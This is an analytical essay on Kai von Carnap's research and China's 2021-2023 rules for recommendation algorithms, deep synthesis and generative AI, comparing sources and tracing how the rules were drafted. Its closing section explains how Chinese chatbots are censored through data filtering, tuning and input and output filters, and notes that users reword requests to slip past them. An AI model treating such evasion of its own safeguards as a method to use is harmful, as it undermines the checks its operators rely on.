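# Kai von Carnap on China's rules for algorithms and generative AI

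## Von Carnap's work and the tech crackdown of 2020 and 2021

Kai von Carnap is a German researcher of China's digital policy and the Chinese internet. He is a former analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, according to its profile *Kai von Carnap*. Since October 2024 he has been a research associate at the University of Trier, where he works on a project about Europe's digital sovereignty. He is also writing a doctorate there on global internet governance and the interplay of digital technology and state power. He was an associate fellow at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) from June 2024 until May 2026, according to DGAP's profile *Kai von Carnap*. The University of Trier's page on him still lists that fellowship as current, so the page is probably some months old, but his Trier post is the latest that any of these institutions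 lists.

Between March 2022 and August 2023, China brought in three sets of rules for algorithms and artificial intelligence. The first covers software that recommends content. The second covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio and video that algorithms make or alter. The third, the Interim Measures, covers generative AI services open to the public, including chatbots such as Ernie Bot, from the search company Baidu. Von Carnap came to this field through his work on the internet's infrastructure and the Chinese state's dealings with the companies that run it, and he has written far more about those subjects than about AI.

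### His publications

Von Carnap's first topic was Chinese blockchains, on which he wrote a comment in April 2019 and a longer report in March 2021. Both are listed on MERICS's *Digital China* page. He wrote about China's state digital currency in November 2020 and May 2023, and about Beijing's oversight of data crossing China's borders in July 2022. He also co-wrote two reports in 2020, one in May on the platform economy, with Rebecca Arcesati, Anna Holzmann, Kristin Shi-Kupfer and Claudia Wessling, and one in June on using data to manage Covid-19, with Katja Drinhausen and Shi-Kupfer.

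In 2023 he turned to the splitting of the global internet into national pieces. In February he published a comment on the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites. Three days later he and Antonia Hmaidi published a second, *Fragmenting network protocols*, on a Chinese routing system that lets senders tell the network what kind of content a data packet holds. That April they argued that Europe should regulate TikTok rather than ban it, and they wrote the chapter on protocols in *Fragmenting cyberspace*, a November report by Arcesati, von Carnap and colleagues. His last MERICS report, *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024), covers Chinese data that foreigners can no longer access. His most recent listed work, the DGAP memo *The New Geopolitics of Online Identities* (von Carnap, 2025), is about a state-run digital identity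 that takes the job of verifying users away from private platforms.

The only one of these titles that mentions AI is *AI entanglements*, a November 2023 report with Arcesati, Wendy Chang and Hmaidi on collaboration between Europe and China. Arcesati alone wrote the August 2023 MERICS comment on the generative AI rules, though readers might easily take it for von Carnap's. None of his listed works is mainly about the three sets of rules. The closest is a late 2021 article on the crackdown on China's tech companies, which mentions algorithms in a single clause.

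### Regulators, platforms and algorithms

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, would later write the AI rules. It dates from 2014 and belongs to the Party as much as to the state. It also led the drafting of the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2022) study of the registry that the regulation created.

Chinese internet companies were already liable for what their users posted. In China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem*, Vincent Brussee, then von Carnap's colleague at MERICS, compares the system to a matryoshka doll. An app store is responsible for the apps it carries, each app for the content on it, and a group chat's moderator for the messages in it. If a platform's software recommends a post that criticises Xi Jinping, the platform is liable along with the person who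 wrote it.

Since 2019 the authorities have sorted content into three classes. Illegal information, which includes whatever harms "national security", can bring criminal charges. Negative information is vulgar or sensational material. Ordinary users seldom get into trouble for it, but a platform that fails to resist it can lose its licence. Positive information reflects well on the Party or on Chinese culture, and platforms must promote it. Brussee adds that regulators judge companies more by results than by effort, so companies are cautious and delete too much.

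That third class explains much of the official interest in recommendation algorithms. A recommendation algorithm is software that picks and ranks what each user sees, including what takes the place of deleted posts, usually by predicting from past behaviour what will hold that person's attention. The news app Jinri Toutiao built its business on one. Qu and Shen's *Controlling hearts and minds* describes how computers chose the app's articles, where a newspaper would have had editors. Toutiao's owner, ByteDance, went on to make TikTok. The company makes its money from advertising, so it earns more the longer people stay. Fortune (2021) even calls such software fundamentally designed to encourage addiction.

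Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model answers a question by repeating that prediction, using each new piece to help predict the next. A censor can, at least in principle, read the posts that a recommendation algorithm chooses from before users see them, but a language model's sentences do not exist until a user asks for them. In 2021, though, Chinese regulators were still thinking about shops, taxis and news feeds.

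### The article by von Carnap and Tan

Von Carnap wrote about the crackdown with Valarie Tan, another MERICS analyst. One version of their text, *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, is on the MERICS website, and The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, ran another in December 2021.

Both open on 24 October 2020, when Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, told China's financial elite that their incompetence had left the country with a badly underdeveloped financial system, and hinted that his own financial technology might fix it. Von Carnap and Tan see this as the moment Beijing moved "from toleration to confrontation" with the tech giants. On the same day, 14 ministries and agencies launched Operation Cyber Sword, a campaign against abuses in online markets. Von Carnap and Tan say it had six tasks but list only five: live-streamed selling, unfair competition,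 internet advertising, control of online sales, and the illegal trade in animals and plants.

Over the following twelve months, the authorities fined hundreds of companies a total of more than 3 billion dollars and removed apps from the stores, and Ma dropped out of sight for three months. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the agency for competition and consumer protection, handled over 3,000 cases of unfair competition in the first half of 2021 and collected 206 million yuan in fines. The CAC found more than 100 apps breaking the rules on personal data and acted against Didi, the largest ride-hailing company. The paper also cites a report that 80 percent of misleading advertisements leading to outside web pages had disappeared, and it describes layoffs in ad sales, gaming and private tutoring.

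The SAMR fines come to less than 70,000 yuan (about 11,000 dollars) a case, a small sum for a large platform. Most of the 3 billion dollars came from the antitrust fine of 18.2 billion yuan (about 2.8 billion dollars) that SAMR imposed on Alibaba in April 2021. "Hundreds of companies" is therefore accurate for the number of targets but misleading about where the money came from.

The two versions describe the order against Didi differently. According to the MERICS text, the CAC ordered the app "taken offline", whereas according to the version in The Diplomat, it ordered the app removed from app stores. The Diplomat's wording is accurate, because new customers could not download Didi but people who already had it could still call a car.

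Von Carnap and Tan see in the campaign "a consolidation of institutional power" and the gradual rollout of a broad legal framework, though they concede that it seemed to lack a systematic approach and that businesses, especially foreign ones, could not predict what regulators would target next. SAMR was created only in 2018 and could apply the E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019. The CAC had the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and the Data Security Law of 2021. On this reading, 2021 looked chaotic because new agencies were trying out new laws all at once, under pressure from someone the MERICS version does not identify.

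### How well the argument holds

Cyber Sword is the weakest part of the case. *Campaign aims to weed out counterfeit, shoddy goods sold on online platforms* (Wang, 2020) presents it as consumer protection for the year-end shopping season, with food, drugs, cosmetics and Covid-19 protective gear as priorities. Reuters (2020) also describes a campaign focused on e-commerce that would end in December. The authorities had run campaigns under the same name in 2018 and 2019. This one came out on the day of Ma's speech, so officials from 14 agencies can hardly have drafted it in reply. Von Carnap and Tan don't claim that they did, but they suggest a connection by putting the two events side by side. Ten days after the speech, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Ma's financial company. That is a better marker of the turn, but neither version of the article mentions it.

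Translation may also partly explain why one of the five listed tasks, "centralizing control of online sales", sounds like a grab for power. The Chinese word *jizhong* (集中) can mean "centralized", but in campaign language it usually means a concentrated effort. The provincial order for the same campaign, Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *关于印发《陕西省2020网络市场监管专项行动（网剑行动）方案》的通知* (2020), uses it this way, for a concentrated clean-up of the online market's worst problems. Mo (2020), in *Campaign to tackle internet market problems*, lists the sale of fake and shoddy goods where von Carnap and Tan list central control.

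The same order is still good evidence for their larger point. Fourteen provincial bodies signed it, including the propaganda department, the police, customs, the tax office, the forestry bureau and the provincial internet regulator. It cites the E-Commerce Law and a standing "joint conference" of agencies for online markets. The State Council, China's cabinet, had approved a revamp of that conference in July 2020 and put SAMR in the lead, according to China Daily's *Ministries' joint conference system to regulate cyber market* (2020). The agencies therefore had a formal way to act together three months before Ma spoke.

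Official accounts support von Carnap and Tan's inference that the pressure came from above, at least for antitrust. According to the State Administration for Market Regulation's annual antitrust report, *中国反垄断年度执法报告（2020）* (2021), Xi told the Politburo on 30 November 2020 to speed up the revision of competition law. On 11 December the Politburo called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", and five days later a central conference on the economy made this one of eight priorities for 2021. Xi gave the antitrust officials further orders in March and August 2021, according to their chief's interview with state media, which is cited in South China Morning Post's *China tech crackdown*.

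It is harder to tell whether everything else belonged to a single campaign. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in AmCham China's *Crackdown or Reform?* that outsiders were seeing several crackdowns at once, by different regulators and for different purposes, which only looked like one. Risky lending by financial apps, for example, was one target and had little to do with data security at Didi. Her view is closer to theirs than it looks, because agencies can pursue separate aims and all come out stronger, which would still be a consolidation of power. But that wouldn't establish a common plan, which the phrase about agencies "coming together under one flag" seems to suggest.

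Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law, says in Schoenmakers's *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (2021) that the state could already intervene in companies' algorithms fairly easily. The draft rules of that summer added a clear process that companies could not bargain over. If he is right, the new framework mainly made routine a power that the state already used case by case.

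Another doubt was whether the crackdown would last. The legal scholar Zhang called it a volatile policy swing and thought that lobbying by the companies might wear it down. By mid-2022 the mood had softened, and Milken Institute (2022) pointed to the end of the year-long Didi inquiry as a sign. But in July 2022 the CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan, citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Von Carnap and Tan had written that the last of these had "not yet played a big role". The laws stayed in use after the campaign faded, roughly as one would expect if von Carnap and Tan were right about the framework.

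They were less sure about the companies. One heading in the MERICS text is "Business bends to government will", but they also see the line between private firms and the state blurring, and they end by leaving open what role Beijing wants the private sector to have. Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, whose book *Governing Digital China* is the subject of *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026), describe firms such as Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the state, so "bends" is too simple a word for the relationship.

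### The version in The Diplomat

The Diplomat article presents mostly the same facts but explains them much more boldly. It drops the remark about a missing systematic approach and the phrase about consolidation, and instead cites Xi's plan to make China a "Modern Socialist Country" by 2049, with technological self-sufficiency and a closely steered economy. It calls the crackdown "merely the first, immediate result" of carrying out that vision. The MERICS piece mentions these ambitions only in its last paragraph, as the wider setting of the institutional changes. The stronger claim is also harder to test, since almost any measure of 2021 could count as a step towards a goal that, by the article's own account, has no fixed benchmarks. Carnegie Endowment (2024) research suggests instead that China's AI rules came out of a process with many rounds and many participants.

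Von Carnap took the bolder argument further in an article he wrote alone, *Xi Jinping and the CCP's expanding technology agenda* (The Strategist, 2022). He treats the "regulatory wave" as one part of a move to a government-steered market economy, and traces it to the study sessions where Party leaders discuss new technologies. The article mentions AI as a field in which Xi wanted China to lead, but does not discuss how the state should regulate it.

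The Diplomat text also includes a judgement missing from the MERICS version: "A clean-up of unfair business practices is long overdue." The authors acknowledge there that the companies grew so fast partly because nobody was supervising them, and that their business models carried real financial risks. This makes the article fairer, because a state can use the same measures to extend its control and to deal with genuine abuses. The MERICS version puts "regulatory problems" in quotation marks, and its readers might think the abuses were a pretext.

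Both versions mention an upcoming "three-year clean-up program for algorithms" without giving details. The phrase most likely refers to the guidelines that the CAC and eight other bodies issued in September 2021, which allowed about three years to build a system for governing algorithms. The guidelines called for permanent arrangements, including a registry where companies would file their algorithms with the state, whereas "clean-up" suggests another temporary campaign like Cyber Sword.

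## The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, 2021 to 2023

The CAC published the draft recommendation algorithm provisions on 27 August 2021, three weeks before the September guidelines. The CAC, SAMR, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology signed the final version on 31 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The draft deep synthesis provisions came out on 28 January 2022. The CAC and the same two ministries, but not SAMR, signed the final version on 25 November, and it took effect on 10 January 2023.

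### What the recommendation algorithm provisions require

*Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives the final text of the recommendation rules in English and lists the changes since the draft. The rules cover more than their title suggests. Article 2 applies them to anyone in mainland China who uses algorithms to provide information to users online, including by generating, ranking or personalising content or filtering searches. It also mentions dispatching, so the same rules apply to news feeds and to systems that send couriers to restaurants.

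Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting news and sentiment. Under Article 11, they must show such content on front pages, in pop-ups and in lists of hot searches, and must keep a way for staff to intervene manually. Yet Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate the same lists, or to hide information, to influence public opinion. The two articles are compatible only if someone other than the company decides what counts as manipulation. For example, an employee who moves a speech by Xi up the hot searches is carrying out Article 11, but burying a scandal about the company's founder would break Article 14.

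Under Article 17, a company can offer users either an off switch or a version that ignores their personal characteristics, so someone who opts out may still get a feed ranked by software. Users also can't opt out of the content that Article 11 requires on the front page. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese media promoted the rules at home for giving users the choice to "turn off the algorithm", which overstates this right. Users can also delete the tags that a company has attached to them, and can demand an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Creemers told Schoenmakers that a 2019 consumer protection law, by which he probably meant the E-Commerce Law, already gave shoppers something similar to the off switch.

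Article 21 bars companies from using people's habits and preferences to set "unreasonably" different prices, for instance by charging a loyal customer more for the same hotel room. Article 20 requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to respect workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the software that assigns orders and calculates wages. Neither article contains a number, so a platform can't tell from the text how large a price gap is reasonable or how many minutes a courier should have for a delivery. Article 8 requires companies to avoid designs that lead users into addiction or overspending. The August draft also prohibited "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final Article 10 prohibits only tags based on illegal or harmful content.

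Under Article 31, a company that hides the off switch and refuses to correct this faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about 16,000 dollars at the time. Regulators can also suspend its updates, which would hurt a news app far more. Article 31 does not cover breaches of the articles on workers and prices, so regulators must find a penalty for those in another law.

### Algorithm filing and the security assessment

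Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file their algorithms. Roughly, these are services where people can air opinions in public, or that could move many people to act, for example to join a protest. Within ten working days of launch, the company must submit its name, the form of service, the area of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish (Article 24). The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a filing number, and can refuse only if the papers are incomplete (Article 25). The company must display the number on its site or app (Article 26). On paper, filing is a registration and not a permit, although the CAC later handled chatbots quite differently.

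The CAC released the first 30 filings in August 2022, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that they contained almost no useful detail. The filing from the social media platform Weibo, for instance, gave a formula that an outsider could have guessed: a topic's place on the hot search list depends on the sum of its popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, multiplied by a coefficient for interaction.

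Sheehan and Du learned more from the registry's user manual, whose screenshots show the forms companies fill in. Companies must name every dataset they used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or their own, and say where it came from. They must also state whether the software takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment as a PDF. The public sees none of this. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies were also handing over their code, though some observers had assumed they were.

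They compare the filings to model cards, the short descriptions that some AI developers publish of their systems. A model card typically reports how well a system performs, often for different groups of people. The Chinese forms mainly cover security, as the state defines it. It is doubtful that officials could do much with the answers in 2022. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

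Sheehan traces the first public call for such a registry to 2016, when a student died after bogus medical treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its search results for money. During the drafting, one expert also pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of algorithms. That directory helps citizens check on their government by listing software that city agencies use, whereas the Chinese registry covers companies and discloses more to the government than to citizens.

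The wording about public opinion and mobilisation is older than the registry. According to China Justice Observer, it appears in rules on new technology for online news that took effect on 1 December 2017. The CAC extended it to the rest of the internet in rules that took effect on 30 November 2018, and Creemers (2018) gives their text in an earlier *Translation*. They count forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and mini-apps as able to influence the public, along with any other service that gives people a channel for their opinions or could incite them to act. This broad definition helps explain why the first algorithm filings included apps recommending parenting tips.

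Article 27 of the recommendation algorithm provisions requires a security assessment from the same services, "according to relevant State regulations", which in practice points back to 2018. Under those rules, a company must assess itself, or hire someone to do it, when

- it launches such a service or adds such a function;
- new technology greatly changes the service's influence on the public;
- its user numbers rise markedly, with the same effect;
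- illegal or harmful content has spread despite its safeguards;
- the local internet regulator or the police tell it to in writing.

In the first two cases the report is due before launch, and in the others within 30 working days. A new social app therefore submits its security assessment before it opens and its algorithm filing afterwards. The assessment covers whether the company employs enough moderators, checks users' real identities, logs their activity, and can help the police and the state security services. The China Media Project attributes the rules to the leadership's wish to head off shocks from new technology. The rules make more sense as a test of whether the state could trace and stop a crowd than as a test of software.

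### What the deep synthesis provisions added

Article 9 of the recommendation algorithm provisions already required platforms that found unlabelled generated material to label it before passing it on. The deep synthesis provisions place the labelling duty on the companies whose tools make the material. In AGORA's English text, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), Article 23 defines deep synthesis broadly enough to include music, restored photographs, 3D scenes and question-and-answer programs.

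The deep synthesis provisions require two kinds of marking. Companies must mark everything their users generate, without interfering with use (Article 16). They must also add a conspicuous label where the public might mistake the result for real (Article 17). This applies to programs that write or converse like a person, imitated voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may remove or hide the marks (Article 18). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cite the provisions on both recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis as part of their legal basis.

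Article 9 requires companies to verify users' identities, for example by mobile number or identity card, and to block unverified users from publishing. Article 10 goes further than the older rules on posts by requiring companies to review what users type or upload and what the software produces, even if the user never shows either to anyone. If companies find illegal or negative content, they must keep a record, report it and act against the user, up to closing the account.

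If someone uses a service to spread false information, the company must promptly rebut the rumour and report it (Article 11). The rule's effect depends on who decides what is false. Brussee pointed out in China Observers that officials use "false information" both for untrue statements and for politically unwanted ones.

Companies have modest duties over training data. Article 14 requires them to keep the data secure and follow the rules on personal information. If a tool can alter faces or voices, the company must prompt the user to inform the person concerned and get their consent, but it does not have to check whether the user has done so. The article does not require training data to be accurate or politically acceptable. The CAC took up that subject only in 2023.

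Article 19 extends algorithm filing to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind someone else's product. Article 15 requires a security assessment for tools that generate or edit faces or voices, or other material that might involve national security or "the nation's image". Article 13 requires app stores to check that the services they carry have completed their filings and assessments, which adds a layer to the oversight that Brussee compares to a matryoshka doll.

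### The data island and the fortified courtyard

Von Carnap worked on a different part of Chinese internet policy in these years. For *Fragmenting cyberspace*, the November 2023 report by Arcesati and colleagues, he wrote the chapter on apps and websites and co-wrote the one on data with Arcesati. The team finished most of its research by December 2022, when the recommendation algorithm provisions had been in force for nine months and the deep synthesis provisions had not yet taken effect.

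Von Carnap and Arcesati describe China as a "data island" whose government controls what data comes in and, above all, what leaves. The Cybersecurity Law makes operators of critical infrastructure store personal and "important" data inside the country. Mapping and genetic data must also stay there, and in 2018 the science ministry fined the genomics company BGI for exporting human genome information. Much other data can leave with approval. Von Carnap and Arcesati stop short of calling China a fortress, with good reason, since China and Hong Kong carried 23 percent of the world's cross-border data traffic in 2019 and a complete cut-off would be very expensive. In October 2023 the CAC proposed loosening the export rules.

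They also write that China's rules on data overlap in part with its system of censorship, "but they are not the same". They say little more about this, though their examples support it. BGI's offence had nothing to do with speech. But when someone leaked over a billion records from a Shanghai police database in July 2022, the authorities summoned executives of Alibaba's cloud company, which hosted the data, and censored online comment about the leak. The rules on algorithms would have been another example, because the same document contains a user's right to delete tags, which concerns data, and a duty to promote mainstream values, which concerns content. The chapter on data discusses neither set of provisions.

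In his solo chapter, von Carnap argues that regulators turned the "walled gardens" of companies like Tencent into a "fortified courtyard". The state made platforms inside China allow links to their competitors and banned contracts that tied sellers to one platform, but it raised the barriers to the outside world. He thinks barriers between platforms remain, since platforms must still put permitted outside links on a whitelist and search engines still cannot index much of their content. That also suits the censors, because people have more trouble finding anything outside their own feeds.

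This chapter contains von Carnap's only two direct comments on the algorithm rules. He lists recommendation algorithms among the things regulators had targeted, citing his own article with Tan. He also writes that the CAC "forbade algorithms that restrict information from other online service providers", citing Article 15. The article forbids only "unreasonable" restrictions on other providers, which leaves platforms some room, and it also forbids monopolistic conduct. It was not in the August draft, and Sheehan thinks that SAMR, one of the new signatories, most likely asked for it, so SAMR may have been more responsible for it than the CAC. Still, von Carnap was right to see the clause as part of the attack on closed platforms, and CFR, the American foreign policy institute, also places the rules within China's antitrust agenda. He appears to have published nothing on the deep synthesis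 provisions.

His evidence for the outer wall is a test of 18 popular platforms. Thirteen did not accept phone numbers from every country, and six, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, accepted only Chinese (+86) numbers. None let a user register with an email address alone. Still, ten of the 18 accepted numbers from more than 100 countries. The six that accepted only Chinese numbers are more telling, because four of them are company databases or the academic library CNKI, on which foreign researchers rely. Brussee and von Carnap later reported that the authorities were requiring such data providers to restrict foreign access.

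Von Carnap writes that real-name registration was meant to prevent people from organising against the Party online, and also to curb fraud. The rules on algorithms fit the first purpose well, because the security assessment tests for "social mobilization" and identity checks together. Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions extends these checks to generated content.

Von Carnap's claim that CAC rules of 2021 for 39 types of app made phone numbers the minimum requirement for registration is weaker. His description matches rules from March 2021 that mainly limited what apps could demand. The rules listed the personal data each type of app needed for its basic service, and apps could not turn away users who refused to give more. For short video and news apps, the rules listed no necessary data. The state was using these rules to protect users from companies, even as it made users easier for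 the state to identify.

### State control and the people who shaped the rules

Other writers also read the algorithm rules mainly as a means of control. *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* (Bundtzen, 2022) calls them a new attempt to strengthen the state's control over online discourse. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes information control as a central goal of all the Chinese AI rules it examines, and Sheehan's later paper traces the recommendation algorithm provisions to ByteDance's news app, Toutiao. Before Toutiao, the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for putting a story in front of readers. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach anyone values. Within days the Party's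 main newspaper replied that algorithms made such editors more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised.

Sheehan disputes that the rules simply came down from the top. The CAC knew how to control content but had less technical and legal expertise in AI, and it could consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. Some of them drafted passages. In 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a committee to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and a year later the Party's Central Committee listed both as subjects for new laws. Sheehan sees this as a success for the CAC, which had got its own concerns onto the leadership's agenda.

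Sheehan's strongest example is the protection for couriers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into how delivery apps set such short times that riders ran red lights and some died. The article drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists and caused a national outcry. Within a year the CAC had included worker protections in its draft, and advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason. His evidence that New York's directory influenced the rules is much thinner, since it rests on one expert's mention of it.

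The platforms responded. Meituan stated in its public filing that its software makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. *China's Regulations on Algorithms* (2023), published by the German political foundation FES, expected the rules to improve platform work. Sheehan is more cautious and mentions anecdotal evidence that the job is still gruelling. The state was willing to help the workers but not to let them organise, and Sheehan reports that police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes.

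Sheehan concludes that the rules protect Chinese citizens from companies but not from the party-state. Von Carnap and Arcesati make the same argument about the Personal Information Protection Law, which restrains companies but lets state bodies collect people's data without their consent. A courier still benefits from having a right against Meituan, though that right doesn't reduce the state's control.

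Von Carnap and Sheehan disagree about where the rules come from. Von Carnap names the Party's aim of extending its legal codes to the internet as a central driver, and describes a "battle" between regulators and private companies. This explains Article 11 and real-name registration well, but not why an internet censor would write rules about couriers' rest. Sheehan's account is clearly better on that point, because he spoke to people who took part. The courier rules hardly matter to von Carnap's question, which was why the Chinese internet was closing to outsiders.

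The companies did not always oppose the regulators. Regulators had been planning rules on "deepfakes" when Tencent's research institute argued, in a May 2020 report, that the word stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the term before. Twenty months later it was in the title of the CAC's draft, though Sheehan could not establish how the regulators came to adopt it. To show that the technology was useful, Tencent's report had also described many harmless kinds of generated media, and the CAC's definition covers these too. If the regulators also took their scope from Tencent, the report made the rules much broader as well as giving them a milder name. The rules were broad enough to cover chatbots, and the CAC signed them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

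## The 2023 generative AI measures and the release of Ernie Bot

Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* says ChatGPT set off a nationwide fervour in China to build something similar. The authorities first told Tencent, Ant Group and other large companies not to offer ChatGPT to their users, according to The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?*, and a Chinese chatbot called ChatYuan was suspended within days. Neither step needed a new law, but Baidu and its competitors were preparing their own chatbots, and the deep synthesis provisions barely covered the data that went into them. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI.

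### Von Carnap's comments on generative AI

Von Carnap appears to have made no public statement of his own about ChatGPT, the Interim Measures or Ernie Bot. MERICS's topic page *Artificial Intelligence* shows that Arcesati and Wendy Chang wrote the institute's comments on Ernie Bot. In February 2023, an unsigned item in its German newsletter, MERICS's *China Essentials* (2023), left open how far the state would tolerate chatbots' output, even if they had been trained on the censored Chinese internet.

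The late April issue of MERICS's *China Essentials* quotes von Carnap on foreign technology companies in China. He expected Beijing to court those whose technology it still needed and to replace the others with domestic firms where it could. The same issue covers the draft rules on generative AI in a separate news item, without comment from him.

Von Carnap came closest to the subject in half a sentence of a report he wrote with three co-authors. *AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023) says that China "has made headways in algorithmic regulation" and has dealt with specific applications, including generative AI. The remark is mildly approving, since it comes just after a statement that the EU and China lead the world in AI governance. The report doesn't discuss what the rules require, and its examples of AI as a means of control are surveillance and Xinjiang.

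The report focuses on research. It counts 36,951 English-language papers on AI that researchers in China and Europe wrote together between 2017 and 2022. Only 1,444 dealt with natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, compared with 7,753 on computer vision. In 16,386 of the papers, or 44 percent, the Chinese partner belonged to the military or had close ties to it. The report recommends checking partners and projects more carefully but advises against ending collaboration altogether.

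### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC issued the April draft alone. Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures, which bear the date 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) notes. The new signatories included the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, whose job is partly to help companies grow. The main differences are these:

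| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects (Article 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
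| Core socialist values | Content must reflect them (Article 4) | Providers and users must uphold them (Article 4) |
| Liability for output | Providers are responsible as the producers of the content (Article 5) | Providers are responsible as producers of online information content (Article 9) |
| Services not open to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt (Article 2) |
| Correcting a bad answer | Retrain the model within three months (Article 15) | Remove the content, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline (Article 14) |
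| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty (Article 20) | None beyond those in other laws (Article 21) |

The two changes on accuracy matter most to engineers. A language model produces likely text, which is often true but sometimes invented. No developer in 2023 could guarantee that all of a model's output would be true, or vouch for every page in a training set collected from the web. Taken literally, the draft would have made every chatbot illegal. The final measures require companies to work towards accuracy rather than guarantee it. However, Brussee observes that Chinese regulators judge companies mainly by results, which suggests that companies could not rely too much on this difference.

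The final text left the clause on core socialist values almost unchanged, but widened it slightly to bind the people who use a chatbot as well as the company that runs it. The Party's twelve values include prosperity, democracy, freedom, patriotism and friendship, and nobody could use them to check a chatbot's answer to a routine question, such as one about train times. The prohibitions that follow in the same article are more concrete, and include subversion of state power, attempts to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.

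Liability also stayed with a chatbot's provider, which counts as a producer and so is legally closer to the author of a post than to the platform that carries it. The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation* mentions a technology executive who feared being held to account for whatever a chatbot said. The Interim Measures let the provider set out its own and the user's obligations in a service agreement, but such an agreement gives the provider little defence against the CAC.

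The largest concession is the exemption for companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A bank can give its staff a model that summarises contracts, and a laboratory can train a new one, without going through the procedures in the Interim Measures. Chinese developers could therefore build and test models freely, and would have to meet the censors' full requirements only when they released a model to the public.

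Arcesati, in MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, calls the final rules considerably less restrictive than the draft and takes them as a sign that the CAC had listened to industry. Dawn's *China’s new rules on AI-generated content* (2023) also describes them as a watered-down version of the draft. Both descriptions fit most of the table, but Arcesati's title overstates the change, since the censors backed down over accuracy, deadlines and fines and kept nearly everything on political content. She herself says that filtering unwanted information remained a major concern, though not the only one. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, a legal analysis, finds the same tension between risk and innovation within the provisions. Articles 5 and 6, for instance, encourage companies to share computing power and the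 state to open up public data for training.

### Why a chatbot is harder to censor than a feed

A chatbot's provider has a model, an enormous set of numbers fixed in training, rather than a stock of posts it can search or delete. An engineer can't simply delete a particular group of those numbers to make the model forget 4 June 1989, when troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. The model may also piece together a forbidden subject from permitted ones. Since it can word its answer differently each time, a harmless reply in testing doesn't guarantee a harmless reply to a customer.

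Users can also change their wording. In an example from The Wire China, someone asks an image generator for a horse in a pool of red liquid and gets what looks like a slaughtered horse without mentioning blood. *A Red Flag*, a legal study, predicts that the speed and realism of generated content will pose extreme challenges for state control.

Training data is another problem. A Peking University professor cited by The China Project put English at 60.4 percent of the content on the world's top 10 million websites and Chinese at 1.4 percent. A developer who wants a capable model will therefore want a lot of foreign text, including the kind of material the Great Firewall is meant to block. Excluding it makes the model politically safer but leaves much less training data.

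Companies deal with this by censoring at several points. They select the training data, for example by excluding whole sites and searching the rest for banned terms. They then train the model further on examples of good and bad answers, often with people rating the results, until it tends to decline certain questions or give the official line. Once the service is running, one filter checks the user's question before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer, sometimes as the words appear. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a later test of three Chinese chatbots, describes this as real-time censorship.

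Each of these methods has a weakness. A list of banned words takes little computing power but blocks innocent questions and misses disguised ones. A model trained on nothing about 1989 can't reveal much about it, but it also can't detect a veiled question about it. Baidu had a head start with the filters because, as The Wire China points out, the big platforms already had large databases of sensitive terms from years of censoring search results and social media.

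### How Ernie Bot reached the public

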